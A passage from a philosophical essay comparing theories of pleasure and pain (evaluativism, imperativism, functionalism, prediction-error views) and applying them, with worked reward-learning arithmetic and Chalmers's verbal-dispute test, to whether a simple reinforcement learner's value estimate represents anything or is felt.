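*Reasons and Theories of Sensory Affect* (Aydede and Fulkerson, 2019) describes Sally, who burns her finger on a hot pan. Her pain locates damage in her finger, and it is also unpleasant. Pain can occur without this unpleasantness. Some people with brain damage have a condition called pain asymbolia, in which they report feeling pain but deny that it is unpleasant and do nothing to avoid it. A theory of valence has to explain the unpleasantness as well as the sensation.

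| Account | Why Sally's pain is unpleasant | What the unpleasantness is directed at |
|---|---|---|
| Bare feel | It has a basic felt quality | Nothing |
| Evaluativism | It represents the burn as bad | The burn |
| World-directed imperativism | It commands her to get rid of the burn | The burn |
| Experience-directed imperativism | It commands her to have less of the pain | The pain |
| Functionalism | Her brain uses information about the burn to motivate her | The burn, though only the pain is unpleasant in itself |

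The bare-feel view fits common sense, since anyone in pain seems able to tell without a theory that the pain is unpleasant. Its main difficulty is that headaches, sunburn and nausea are all unpleasant but don't obviously share a single quality. Defenders can answer that the quality varies along a common dimension, as colours do.

Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *Loopy Regulations*, object that appealing to a bare quality of experience could not make sense of what people do. If someone asks why you treated a stick as straight, "it looked straight" is a good answer, and "I was having a certain quality of experience" is not. But "it hurt" seems a good answer if someone asks why Sally took a painkiller. The objection is stronger against a quality that merely happens to accompany pain than against one that is unpleasant by nature. On the bare-feel view, however, we could not tell from the learner's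 numbers whether it had any valence, because two learners could have the same numbers and differ in how they felt.

### Representing things as good or bad

In 2018 the philosopher Peter Carruthers took the bare-feel view to be the main rival to evaluativism. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, argued that valence more plausibly represents value, in a way that does not require concepts of good and bad. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, specifies that it represents *adaptive* value, meaning roughly how far something helps or harms an animal's prospects of surviving and reproducing. The argument runs as follows:

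1. Valence arises when an animal appraises things. Natural selection fixed the value of some of them, such as food and injury, and learning links others to these. Someone who vomits the morning after a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks.
2. Valence therefore carries information about adaptive value.
3. Animals use valence to choose, to learn and to direct their attention, and these uses are helpful because valence carries that information.
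4. According to theories that base content on information and function, valence therefore represents adaptive value.

This argument also explains why valence comes in degrees. Carruthers compares valence to our rough sense of number, in which a larger state stands for a larger quantity. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye similarly hold that one pain feels worse than another because it represents the body as being in a worse condition.

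Kauppinen objects in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence* (2020) that an experience can vary with what is good for a creature without presenting anything *as* good. Blood sugar, for example, rises after a meal but does not present the meal as good. Carruthers can reply that animals use valence, but not blood sugar, to compare their options. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the animal's use of the state part of the explanation.

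Evaluativists have a harder time explaining why it makes sense to take painkillers. Painkillers do nothing for Sally's finger, so if her pain is unpleasant because it represents the burn as bad, taking one seems as irrational as shooting a messenger for bringing bad news. The philosopher David Bain answers that unpleasant experiences are themselves bad for us, and that we want to avoid what is bad for us. Barlassina and Hayward reply that merely representing something as bad cannot be what makes an experience bad for us. For example, we believe that jumping off a cliff would be terrible, and we are glad to have that belief. An evaluativist therefore has to say what makes the pain bad other than its content, "this burn is bad."

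On Carruthers's account of learning, an animal about to eat an apple expects a certain degree of pleasure. If eating the apple is more pleasant than expected, an error signal raises the stored value of apples. In the single-cue learner, valence would then be closest to r when the juice arrives and to V when the learner anticipates it. The prediction error would not be a valence, because the learner calculates it from r and V.

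An artificial learner has a further problem, because juice does not help it survive or reproduce. Its reward signal r plays the same role in learning that valence does in Carruthers's account, but there is no adaptive value for r to represent unless training can provide a substitute.

### Commanding more or less

Imperativists think valence has the direction of fit of a command. Their best argument is that pleasure and pain move us to act by themselves, whereas a description seems to do so only with a separate desire. Barlassina and Hayward give the example of someone who bites into an extremely hot pepper by mistake and gulps milk, despite knowing that the pepper has done no damage. If the burning sensation only represented the mouth as badly damaged, this person should discount it. But a command cannot be false, so knowing there is no damage does not cancel it.

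Manolo Martínez holds that an unpleasant pain commands us to get rid of a bodily disturbance. In *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, he proposed this to repair PANIC, Tye's theory of experience, which had trouble explaining why pain hurts. But a command about the body doesn't explain why people take painkillers. Martínez later suggested that a command we can no longer usefully obey becomes like spam, which is why we try to stop it. Barlassina and Hayward point out that someone who sprains an ankle wants the pain to stop at once, while they can still do plenty for the ankle. If any insistent command counted as spam, people would also want their most intense pleasures to stop.

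Other imperativists therefore say the command is about experience itself. Kauppinen reports that Colin Klein explains a pain's unpleasantness by a second command not to have that sensation, but Carruthers says Klein has no theory of what makes pain unpleasant. In Barlassina and Hayward's version, the command is for more or less of the experience itself, so a pleasant taste has the content "More of me!" and a pain has the content "Less of me!". This directly explains why people take painkillers. It also allows for moods that are about nothing in the world, since pure misery could consist only of a command for less of itself.

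Experiments on rats also give Barlassina and Hayward some support by suggesting that an animal can enjoy something without pursuing it, or the reverse. Rats with damage to part of the amygdala reject all but very weak salt solutions, yet their facial expressions suggest that they like the taste. Electrical stimulation of another brain region makes rats eat more food even though they seem to find it unpleasant. These results count against any theory that identifies pleasure with a command to get more of the food. They are less of a problem for Carruthers, who separates valence from the urge to act. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he says that the urge is directed at changing the world, whereas valence enters directly into decisions.

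The theory that unpleasant experiences command us to reduce them also has counterexamples. People often cannot help looking at a gruesome accident, and Carruthers argues that the command "Less of me!" should make them look away. Kauppinen notes that a frightened person wants to get away from the bear, not to take a pill that removes fear. A grieving person wants the dead back, not a "grief-killer". Barlassina and Hayward can reply that getting away from the bear is how we usually reduce fear, but someone who had the pill would still have good reason to run. People seem to want both the danger and the feeling gone, so a theory that gives valence only one object must explain the other desire some other way.

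Nothing in the single-cue learner clearly corresponds to "More of me!". A high V leads to approach, but approach does not keep V high, because the dispenser releases juice whatever the learner does. The case would be different if the learner could press a button that set V to 1 without any juice, and learned to press it because it raised V. It would then act to raise its own estimate, much as people take painkillers to change how they feel.

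### Descriptions, concerns and costs

In Kauppinen's account, pain combines a description with a command and links them to something the subject already cares about. If someone twists an ankle, the pain represents the ankle as damaged and commands the person to protect it. The command has authority because the damage bears on the person's standing concern not to suffer bodily damage. People with pain asymbolia seem to lack this concern for their bodies, so the command has no authority for them and their pain is not unpleasant.

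Kauppinen explains the strength of a feeling by how much the command tells the subject to give up. An order to hold the line no matter what is more forceful than an order to hold it unless most of the soldiers would die, although the soldiers obey both orders by holding the line. Likewise, an intense pain commands us to give up more for the sake of the ankle than a mild one does. Our use of painkillers needs a separate explanation, which is that we are also displeased at being in pain and want the pain to stop.

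The obvious objection is that receiving a command doesn't seem bad, so Sally would have no more reason to get rid of a command than to get rid of a message. Kauppinen replies that this assumes the theory is false. If being unpleasant consists in having such a command, then having the command is exactly as bad as unpleasantness is. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why a command should hurt.

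The learner with a thirst number, h, has a simple version of Kauppinen's structure, with h as the standing concern. We could measure the strength of hV by how far the learner will walk. Building this structure took only one multiplication, and few people would say that the learner now feels a craving for juice. Kauppinen doesn't have to say so either, because he is explaining what gives a conscious experience its valence.

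### Valence as a way of using information

For Aydede and Fulkerson, the unpleasantness of Sally's pain is the way her brain processes information about the burn. This processing biases her towards stopping the stimulus, prepares her muscles, assesses how much the burn matters, changes what she will do in future, and feeds into her decisions. They leave the details to neuroscience. They apply "unpleasant" primarily to the pain, and to the burn only because it causes such experiences. Sally can therefore want the pain itself to stop.

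The best argument for explaining good and bad feeling by how the brain uses a state is that the other theories depend on this explanation. Imperativists, who hold that such feelings are commands, have to say what makes a brain state a command rather than a description, and the natural answer is how the brain uses it. If so, that use may be enough to explain the feeling, and calling the state a command may add little. Kauppinen's objection to Carruthers led to a similar result for evaluativism.

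The main objection is that the same processing might occur without any feeling. Aydede and Fulkerson set aside the general problem of how physical processes give rise to experience. The objection is especially relevant to valence because Carruthers, who also gives valence a role in choice and learning, holds that it can play that role unconsciously. In the single-cue learner, V biases approach and changes with learning, so it plays a small part of the role Aydede and Fulkerson describe. Whether the learner does enough to fill that role is a separate question from whether it feels anything.

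### Measuring whether valence describes or commands

Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, look for a test of whether a mental state describes or commands that doesn't rely on how experiences seem. They treat the state as a signal between the senses and behaviour. If it carries more information about the world than about behaviour, this is evidence that it describes, and the reverse is evidence that it commands. States closer to the senses are also more likely to describe, and those closer to action to command.

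Martínez and Barlassina's main example is how pleasant people find different temperatures. A warm stimulus is pleasant when the body is too cold and unpleasant when the body is too hot. Someone who knew only that a stimulus was pleasant could therefore infer very little about the temperature of the stimulus or the body, but could make a good guess about whether the person would seek more of it. Martínez and Barlassina conclude that the pleasantness is a command.

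An evaluativist can answer that pleasantness carries information about how the temperatures of the body and the stimulus combine. Martínez and Barlassina reject this because the combination would be an awkward "either/or" of a cold body with a warm stimulus or a hot body with a cool one. But in both cases the stimulus moves the body back towards its normal temperature, which is the sort of thing Carruthers would expect pleasantness to represent.

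The test also gives an unstable result for V. The learner's readiness to approach depends only on V, so knowing V removes all uncertainty about that readiness. If the dispenser is equally likely to be rich or poor, knowing whether V is at least 0.5 gives only 0.28 bits about the setting, which makes V look like a command. But the whole sequence of past rewards can also be recovered from V. If V is about those rewards, it carries complete information about both them and the readiness to approach, so it would be both a description and a command. We therefore have to settle what V is about before we can use the test to classify its content.

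Martínez and Barlassina have a better reply to Carruthers's evidence from the brain. Carruthers argues that imperativism predicts valence will depend on regions that plan movements or maintain goals, but that it depends mainly on regions researchers associate with value. They answer that the command "get more of this" is neither a movement nor an intention. A marathon runner's pain can command the runner to stop while the runner still intends to finish.

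### Butlin's conditions for reward learners

Butlin, in the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, sets aside the dispute between evaluations and commands and asks what a state has to do. He proposes that a valenced experience is a state with these features:

- It picks out something that is happening or that the system is imagining, such as an action, a situation or a stimulus.
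- It motivates a response that treats the thing as good or bad, such as continuing an action, pursuing a situation or withdrawing from a stimulus. It may do this by changing what the system learns.
- It probably contributes to further cognition rather than directly causing an action.
- It is conscious.

The second condition excludes mere habits. An animal that turns left at a junction only because of past conditioning is not treating the junction as good or bad. Meeting the first three conditions makes a state a candidate for a valenced experience but doesn't show that the system feels anything, because the last condition is separate. Butlin argues that the system doesn't have to be alive, since animals have valenced experiences about external events such as reproduction, and a machine could copy the internal processes behind them.

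He applies the conditions to four kinds of artificial system:

| System | Butlin's initial verdict |
|---|---|
| A simple feedforward network in training | The reward does not produce an experience that evaluates the input, because the network has already processed the input by then |
| A transformer, a kind of network that handles sequences, trained by "algorithm distillation" | Not ruled out, because the network can link past rewards to earlier actions and act differently |
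| The value network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A candidate, because it evaluates possible future positions and affects which moves the program is likely to make |
| The action values of DQN, which plays Atari games | More like feelings of motivation, because they are the end of the evaluation and not a contribution to further thought |

The verdict on feedforward networks rests on the assumption that any experience must arise while the network is processing an input. The case of these networks shows that "receiving a reward" may mean no more than that a training program changes some weights afterwards. AlphaGo's value network, by contrast, evaluates positions after training has ended, so Butlin sees no reason to think a system must still be learning by reinforcement.

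By these conditions, V in the single-cue learner treats the light as good, because it picks out the light and motivates approach. But V sets the readiness to approach directly, so it resembles DQN's action values more than AlphaGo's evaluations. If thirst is added, V contributes to a further step, but that step is a single multiplication, which hardly counts as cognition. Butlin says the conditions on a state's effects need more work, and this case supports him, since it is unclear how much must happen between an evaluation and an action.

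### Feeling as error

Berg (2026) makes a bolder proposal in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It closes the gap between role and feeling by claiming that valence is *identical* to prediction error relative to a goal. Learning depends on the direction of an error as well as its size, and felt valence is also positive or negative, varies in strength and guides learning. Berg argues that it is simpler to treat these as one thing, as physicists did with heat and molecular motion. On this view, a thermostat feels nothing because it does not learn, but even a simple reinforcement learner is minimally conscious.

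Some evidence connects feeling with expectation. In one experiment that Berg cites, people received the same painful heat and the same dose of a painkiller throughout. Expecting relief doubled the drug's benefit, and expecting to feel worse abolished it. In another, with more than 18,000 participants, happiness varied with both recent expectations and recent prediction errors. These results show that expectations affect how people feel, but they don't show that the prediction error is the feeling. In the happiness study, expectations contributed as well as errors.

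Berg's own example of an expected penalty is a problem for identifying good and bad feeling with prediction error. Berg says that when an agent expects a large penalty and receives it, the prediction error is minimal, but the agent still feels bad because it is failing to reach its goal. If so, the feeling must depend on something other than the difference between what the agent expected and what it got.

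Berg also counts two different things as the error. One is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when things go better than expected. The other is the gradient of a loss, which is used to adjust a network's weights to reduce its mistakes. Suppose V is exactly 0.8 and a drop arrives. The temporal-difference error is 0.2, so the event should feel good. But the squared error is 0.04, and the drop has increased the learner's loss, so by the other measure it should feel bad. Berg uses the loss to suggest that current AI systems may have mostly negative experiences during training. That conclusion would not follow if the temporal-difference error were used instead.

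The sign of an error also need not concern good and bad. A learner could use the same rule to predict how bright a lamp will be. A positive error would then mean that the lamp was brighter than expected, which is neither good nor bad in itself. Berg can add that the error must be relative to a goal, but then the goal, rather than the sign, would make the error about good or bad.

### Where zero falls

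Reward learners raise a further problem about good and bad, because the designer chooses where zero falls. Suppose the light stays on, every step brings a drop of juice with probability 0.8, and the task never ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If a drop counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the average value is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The designer could instead subtract 1 from every reward, so that a drop counts as 0 and its absence as −1.

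More generally, suppose the designer replaces every reward r with ar + b, where a is greater than 0. The constant b now arrives at every step, and its discounted total is:

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

Each value V therefore becomes aV + b/(1 − γ). All values stretch by the same factor and shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. With a = 1, b = −1 and γ = 0.9, the shift is −10, and a value of 8 becomes −2.

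Once the values have adjusted, the new error is:

(ar + b) + γ(aV(s′) + b/(1 − γ)) − (aV(s) + b/(1 − γ)) = aδ

The terms containing b cancel, which leaves the old error multiplied by a.

| | Drop = 1, no drop = 0 | Drop = 0, no drop = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | −2 |
| Error after a drop | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error after no drop | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A negative value therefore does not by itself mark anything as bad. A learner choosing between lights worth −2 and −5 approaches the first, and it would do the same if both values were raised by 10, to 8 and 5. This shift does not change the sign of an error, which is a point in favour of Berg's choice of error over value.

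But errors have their own problem with the zero point. In the table they average zero, because the positive errors (0.8 × 0.2) cancel the negative ones (0.2 × 0.8). They would also average zero if juice came on only 20% of steps, once the learner had adjusted to that rate. If valence were error, a learner whose predictions had settled would feel neutral on average, however much or little juice it got.

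The starting value matters too. If V starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the errors sum to 16 by the time V reaches 8, but to −4 by the time it reaches −2. On Berg's theory, the designer's choice of zero point could determine whether the learner's early experience was pleasant, unless the designer also moved the starting value to −10.

Carruthers avoids a shared zero by treating good and bad as two separate magnitudes. He holds that different brain networks process them, and that animals can compare them even though they do not lie on one scale with a midpoint. A learner could likewise keep one number for juice and another for puffs of air, but we would still have to explain what made the second number the bad one. Natural selection might explain this in an animal. For an engineered learner, the best evidence would be that the number makes the learner withdraw, not that it has a minus sign in the code.

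The result about the best policy does not hold for tasks that can end. Suppose the learner can press a button that ends the task, and the designer gives ending a value of 0. The learner should stay if staying is worth 8 and press the button if staying is worth −2, so the sign of V shows whether continuing is better than ending. This comparison still depends on the value the designer gives to ending. If the designer also subtracted 1 for every step after the end, ending would be worth −10, and the learner should stay even when staying is worth −2.

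Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, has argued that even present-day reinforcement learners deserve a very small but nonzero degree of moral concern. If reward learners might have morally important feelings, it matters whether a learner's values range from good to better or from terrible to merely bad. In a continuing task, both kinds of learner could make the same choices and, once their values have settled, have the same prediction errors.

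A learner that presses a button to end its task treats continuing as worse than stopping, but a preference for continuing is only weak evidence of bliss. An animal may struggle to survive a miserable winter because natural selection made it avoid death. Adding 10 to every reward would not be enough to turn agony into bliss either. If the task never ended and the learner's value estimates had adjusted, the numbers in its memory would be larger, but its best policy and its prediction errors would be the same.

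## How much of the dispute is about words

Two people can agree that the single-cue learner stores 0.6875, that four trials produced that number, and that the learner will approach the light fairly readily. They can still disagree about whether the number represents anything and whether the learner is pleased. Since they agree about so much, they may simply be using "represents" and "pleased" in different ways.

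### Banning the contested word

William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

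Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Meanings are often hard to state, so he proposes a test that does not require definitions:

1. Ban the contested word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth bears on the original dispute. Roughly, if they settled the new sentence either way, reasonable people would then agree about the old one.
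3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the facts. If there is none, it was probably about the word.

People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can usually continue their dispute without the word "murderer", because they also disagree about whether he used the knife. People can disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, by contrast, and may still agree about its size, its orbit and everything else.

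Chalmers has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?" Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. We call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, and ask whether the philosophers disagree about either, for example about which one moral responsibility requires. If they don't, the question of which is *really* freedom is about usage, and the study of language can answer it.

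Chalmers applies this to Millikan, who offers her theory as an account of what meaning really is, not of our concept of meaning. He thinks she should say instead that she doesn't care what deserves the name "meaning", and that states with the right history can explain much of what meaning was supposed to explain. People's belief that Swampman's words have meaning would then be no objection to her theory.

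The test has an exception. Suppose two people disagree about whether mice are conscious. If we ban the word "conscious", they can ask whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but this is the same question. If we ban those phrases too, they may be unable to state their disagreement, although it does not seem to be about words. Chalmers attributes this to a lack of vocabulary. He calls such concepts *bedrock*, and his candidates include consciousness and the moral "ought". He adds that other philosophers might include intentional states.

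When nobody can restate a disagreement, it may be bedrock or merely verbal, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to decide. Dennett argues that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and think about its own states, further questions about its consciousness are empty. *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* makes a similar claim about a narrower dispute, arguing that physicalists who deny that there are conscious states and physicalists who accept them differ only about how to make an indeterminate term precise.

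### Strawson on the best terminology

In *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, Strawson suggests that debates about intentionality are largely about how to talk. He argues that we already know the relevant facts, such as what our experience is like, what dogs and robots can do, and what books, mirrors and puddles are like. He thinks philosophers who present their debates as arguments really disagree about "the best way to put things".

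In his own terminology, intentionality requires awareness, and therefore experience, but aboutness does not. A photograph can be about a mountain, and he does not object if someone says that a thermostat's state is about the temperature.

To illustrate this, Strawson imagines several robots that pick up blue cubes and drop them in a box. People programmed the first to do the task, a freak burst of radiation gave the second the same program, the third learned the task, and the fourth came into existence by accident as an exact copy of the first. None of them has intentionality in his sense, because none has experiences. He doesn't mind which of them we say have aboutness. Teleosemantic theories depend on just these differences in history, and the robot that learned is most like the single-cue learner.

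Jerry Fodor wrote to Strawson that a robot's thinking that it is raining need be no different from his own, since he is not usually conscious of his thoughts. Fodor and Strawson could agree about what the robot does and whether it has experiences. They would then disagree only about whether to call its state a thought, which supports Strawson's diagnosis.

Some of Strawson's other claims are harder to treat as choices of terminology. For example, he says that anyone who grants intentionality to robots because of their behaviour will have no good reason to deny it to puddles. Someone could reply, without using the word "intentionality", that drops of juice keep adjusting V, and V affects what the learner does next, whereas a puddle does nothing with its reflections. This may be a good enough reason to treat the two differently, depending on what the difference explains.

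Strawson also holds that nothing is accurate or inaccurate until there is experience. He says his terminological preference "marks a real and profoundly important difference in nature", the difference between things that have experiences and things that do not. Fodor could accept that difference and still hold that a robot without experiences can be wrong about the weather.

Strawson's choice of words also does not settle what kind of experience real thought requires. He imagines a creature that looks after horses competently, but whose only experiences are of colours and play no part in what it does. He denies that it has real thoughts about horses, so on his view having some experience is not enough. But he admits he cannot say precisely what kind of experience would be.

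### What scientists mean by "representation"

If the dispute about V is verbal, we would expect people to understand "representation" in different ways. For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) emailed 266 neuroscientists who had used the word in recent papers. About half studied place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The others used statistical methods to work out from brain scans what a person was seeing or doing. He asked how they intuitively defined representation, whether it can be measured and, if so, how and at what level of the brain. He received 102 sets of answers.

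All but one of those who answered thought that representation involves something neural and something in the environment. They variously said that the neural activity points to the environmental feature, carries information about it, encodes it, or maps or mirrors it. Only one confined representation to the conscious level. Vilarroya proposed a minimal definition that he thought most of them could accept, on which a neural representation is a pattern of activity that "stands for" some feature of the environment. But this definition does not settle whether V represents the chance of juice, because people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether V stands for it.

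Favela and Machery, in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave people cases to judge instead of using definitions. Their analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, mostly in the United States. Participants read about experiments that recorded how part of the brain responded to pictures, such as faces and houses, and then rated how far they agreed with six descriptions of the activity. Three descriptions were intentional ("represents", "is about" and "identifies"), two were causal ("responds to" and "processes"), and the last was "carries information".

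| What the participants read | Result |
|---|---|
| The response came from a single neuron, or from a whole brain area | This made little difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if it responded only to faces, but there was no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| The area merely responded to faces, or also had a role in a larger network | There was no detectable effect on "represents" |
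| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house, and philosophers were less unwilling |

A large majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged particular cases, their average answer for "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree". They preferred the causal descriptions and "carries information". Their answers for "represents" clustered around the middle of the scale instead of splitting between agreement and disagreement, which suggests that many of them were unsure whether the word applied.

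Favela and Machery suggest that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke from a fire. They leave open whether scientists should reform the concept or abandon it. *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, went further and said that researchers appear to use the concept in "unclear and confused ways".

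The evidence for that stronger claim is limited. The researchers sent 14,338 invitations, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online, so the participants may not be typical. The result about misrepresentation also has another explanation, since a scientist who sees an area respond to a house may reasonably conclude that it responds to some houses, not that it has misrepresented one.

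Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, questions whether wide use of the word "representation" amounts to an "ism" when it is unclear what theoretical commitments go with it. This is a fair point, because someone who says cognition involves representations may be agreeing to very little. Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title, objects that a concept can have a legitimate role in brain science even if it does not cleanly separate representations from other brain activity.

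Published texts give some support to Baker's point. *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms* finds that in many studies we can replace "represent" with "process" without losing anything. It also identifies a stronger use, in which a state represents a thing by containing information about what makes the thing what it is. If we could extract this information, we could tell whether the person knew what the thing was. Someone can deny that V represents juice in the stronger sense without contradicting someone who says that the learner processes juice.

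### Robots that see red and smell bananas

Words for experience may be equally ambiguous. Philosophers usually put seeing red and feeling pain in the same class, because there is something it is like to do either. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery tested whether people without philosophical training do the same. They described a simple robot that picks out a red box when told to, and asked whether it saw red. They also described the robot getting an electric shock, and asked whether it felt pain. Non-philosophers tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain, whereas philosophers tended to deny both.

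People were also more willing to say that the robot had smelled an unfamiliar chemical than that it had smelled a banana or vomit. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people classify such states by valence, not by whether they feel like something, and are reluctant to attribute pleasant or unpleasant states to a robot.

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan replied with two experiments on smells and felt emotions. They found that valence made no difference to which states people attributed to a simple robot. People's answers depended on what they assumed about its function. For example, someone might doubt that a robot built to move boxes can smell bananas because smelling them has nothing to do with its job. If Buckwalter and Phelan are right, the earlier results are evidence about what people think robots are like, not about how people classify experiences.

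Neither set of experiments could settle whether the single-cue learner feels anything, but both are a reason to be careful with questions such as "Does the learner see the light?" Someone who says a robot saw red may mean that it had an experience of red, or only that it distinguished the red box from the others. Two people who disagree about whether the robot saw red may therefore agree on the facts about the robot.

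### The test applied to the learner

We can now ban "represent", "about", "content", "feel" and their synonyms, and ask what people who disagree about V could still argue about.

| Dispute | What both sides accept | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Does V represent the dispenser's setting, or only track it? | Drops of juice set V, V varies with the setting, and the learner uses V | Whether this explains anything that the update rule does not |
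| Is V minimally contentful, or only part of an activity directed at juice? | Selection can give an animal's approach a target, and the animal can miss it | Whether V itself is mistaken, or only makes the approach more likely to fail |
| Is V's content original or derived? | Someone wrote the rule and named the variable, and the drops set its value | Whether V could be wrong if nobody had a purpose for it |
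| Is a high V pleasure, or only a high value? | The numbers and all their effects | Whether there is anything it is like for the learner |

The dispute over tracking is about what V explains. Suppose again that the dispenser is equally likely to be rich, with a 0.8 chance of juice, or poor, with a 0.2 chance. Suppose also that an animal using the learner's rule approaches only when V is at least 0.5, which happens only after a trial that brought juice. Each time it approaches, it gets whatever juice comes but loses the equivalent of half a drop.

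At the rich setting, the animal approaches on 80% of trials and gains an average of 0.3 of a drop each time, or 0.24 per trial. At the poor setting, it approaches on 20% of trials and loses 0.3 each time, or 0.06 per trial. Averaged over the two settings, it gains 0.09 of a drop per trial. If it always approached, or approached at random, it would gain nothing on average.

To explain this gain, we need both the update rule and the fact that V tends to be high when the dispenser is rich. Defenders of representation can fairly say that this relation helps explain the gain, but Ramsey could accept the whole explanation and call the relation a correlation. If represents₁ means "varies with a condition, and the system uses it for that reason", both sides can agree that V represents₁ the setting in this animal. Whether V *really* represents the setting then looks like a question about usage, unless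 one side can name something further that calling V a representation would explain.

It is harder to tell whether the dispute with Hutto and Myin is about words, because we also have to ban "true" and "accurate". A defender of minimal content can then say that selection favoured a mechanism that keeps V near the chance of juice, and that V is now 0.1125 away from it. Hutto and Myin accept that selection sets standards for what organisms do, so they could accept this too, which would leave very little disagreement about V.

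But Hutto and Myin also disagree with critics such as Bielecka and Miłkowski about whether a purely causal account can explain how solitary animals learn from their mistakes. This is a real dispute about animal learning and the origins of human thought, and it doesn't depend on what we say about V.

Suppose an engineer builds the learner to keep a weighted record of past drops, and a customer uses it to estimate the chance of juice. V is exact for the engineer's purpose and 0.1125 too low for the customer's. Someone who thinks V's content is derived will say these are the only facts about its error. Someone who thinks the content is original will say the history of learning sets its own standard, whatever the engineer or the customer wants.

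If the two sides agree about everyone's purposes and the whole history, they may have little left to dispute except whether to call a departure from that standard an "error". It helps to ask what they expect the standard to explain. It could explain why an animal's learning mechanism exists, since ancestors whose estimates were further off got less juice. The engineered learner's mechanism exists because of the engineer's purpose, so a separate standard has less to explain. Some philosophers, however, use "original" for content that depends on experience, so for them the dispute depends on whether anything is felt.

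If we apply Chalmers's test and ban the words "pleasure", "feel" and "experience", Berg and a critic can still describe the rewards, the values, the errors and everything the learner does. They may agree on all of this but disagree about whether the learner is minimally conscious. Chalmers would call this a bedrock dispute, one that they have no other words to express, while Dennett would say that nothing remains to dispute. The test cannot decide between these views, so the contrast between value and pleasure stays open unless some other argument settles what "conscious" means.

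Other disputes about valence clearly remain when the words "command" and "represent" are banned. For example, Barlassina and Hayward can still argue with Carruthers about why people keep looking at a gruesome accident.

### What depends on the choice of words

If a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do would be to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. Chalmers thinks many philosophical disputes are at least partly verbal and that people too rarely recognise this. But in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* he says he takes more of them to be substantive than Rudolf Carnap did. Carnap tried to dissolve even the mind–body problem as a verbal dispute. When a dispute is only partly verbal, clarifying the language helps people find the substantive part.

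The choice of word can also affect which experiments scientists do. Vilarroya argues that a notion of representation constrains the questions researchers ask, how they design their studies and how they interpret the results. Suppose some quantity in a rat rises when juice follows a light, and nobody yet knows the rule behind it. A researcher who calls the quantity an "estimate of juice" has a reason to test whether it falls when the rat sees someone empty the dispenser. A researcher who calls it the "strength of a habit" would expect it to fall only after the rat has approached several times and found nothing. These words suggest different predictions, so the choice between them is not merely verbal, although it would be for the single-cue learner, whose rule we already know.

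Favela and Machery give an example from brain imaging. Areas that control movement sometimes become active when people use concepts. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concepts, and others think it is incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can resolve this controversy without a clearer account of what makes activity a representation. However, part of the controversy would remain even if researchers stopped using the word "representation", because they could still ask whether disrupting the activity makes people worse at using the concepts.

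Words can have moral consequences too. Chalmers points out that whether a community counts an act as "torture" can seriously affect its attitudes, even if a philosopher could distinguish several senses of the word. Similarly, if a designer shifts the reward scale so that a missing drop counts as −1 instead of 0, an engineer may call the −1 a "penalty" and a newspaper may call it "pain". The shift need not change the learner's best policy, but the choice of word may affect whether people think they are mistreating the learner.

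Neither word is evidence about whether the learner suffers, so choosing a word for its moral effect is risky. Chalmers does allow that there are real questions about what our words ought to mean, given the practical roles they play. *What are we talking about?*, the introduction to a series of essays on representation, proposes a taxonomy that would let scientists choose more or less specific terms without first agreeing on a theory. With such a taxonomy, a researcher could report that a state varies with reward and guides approach. Saying that the state is accurate, or that it hurts, would be a separate claim.
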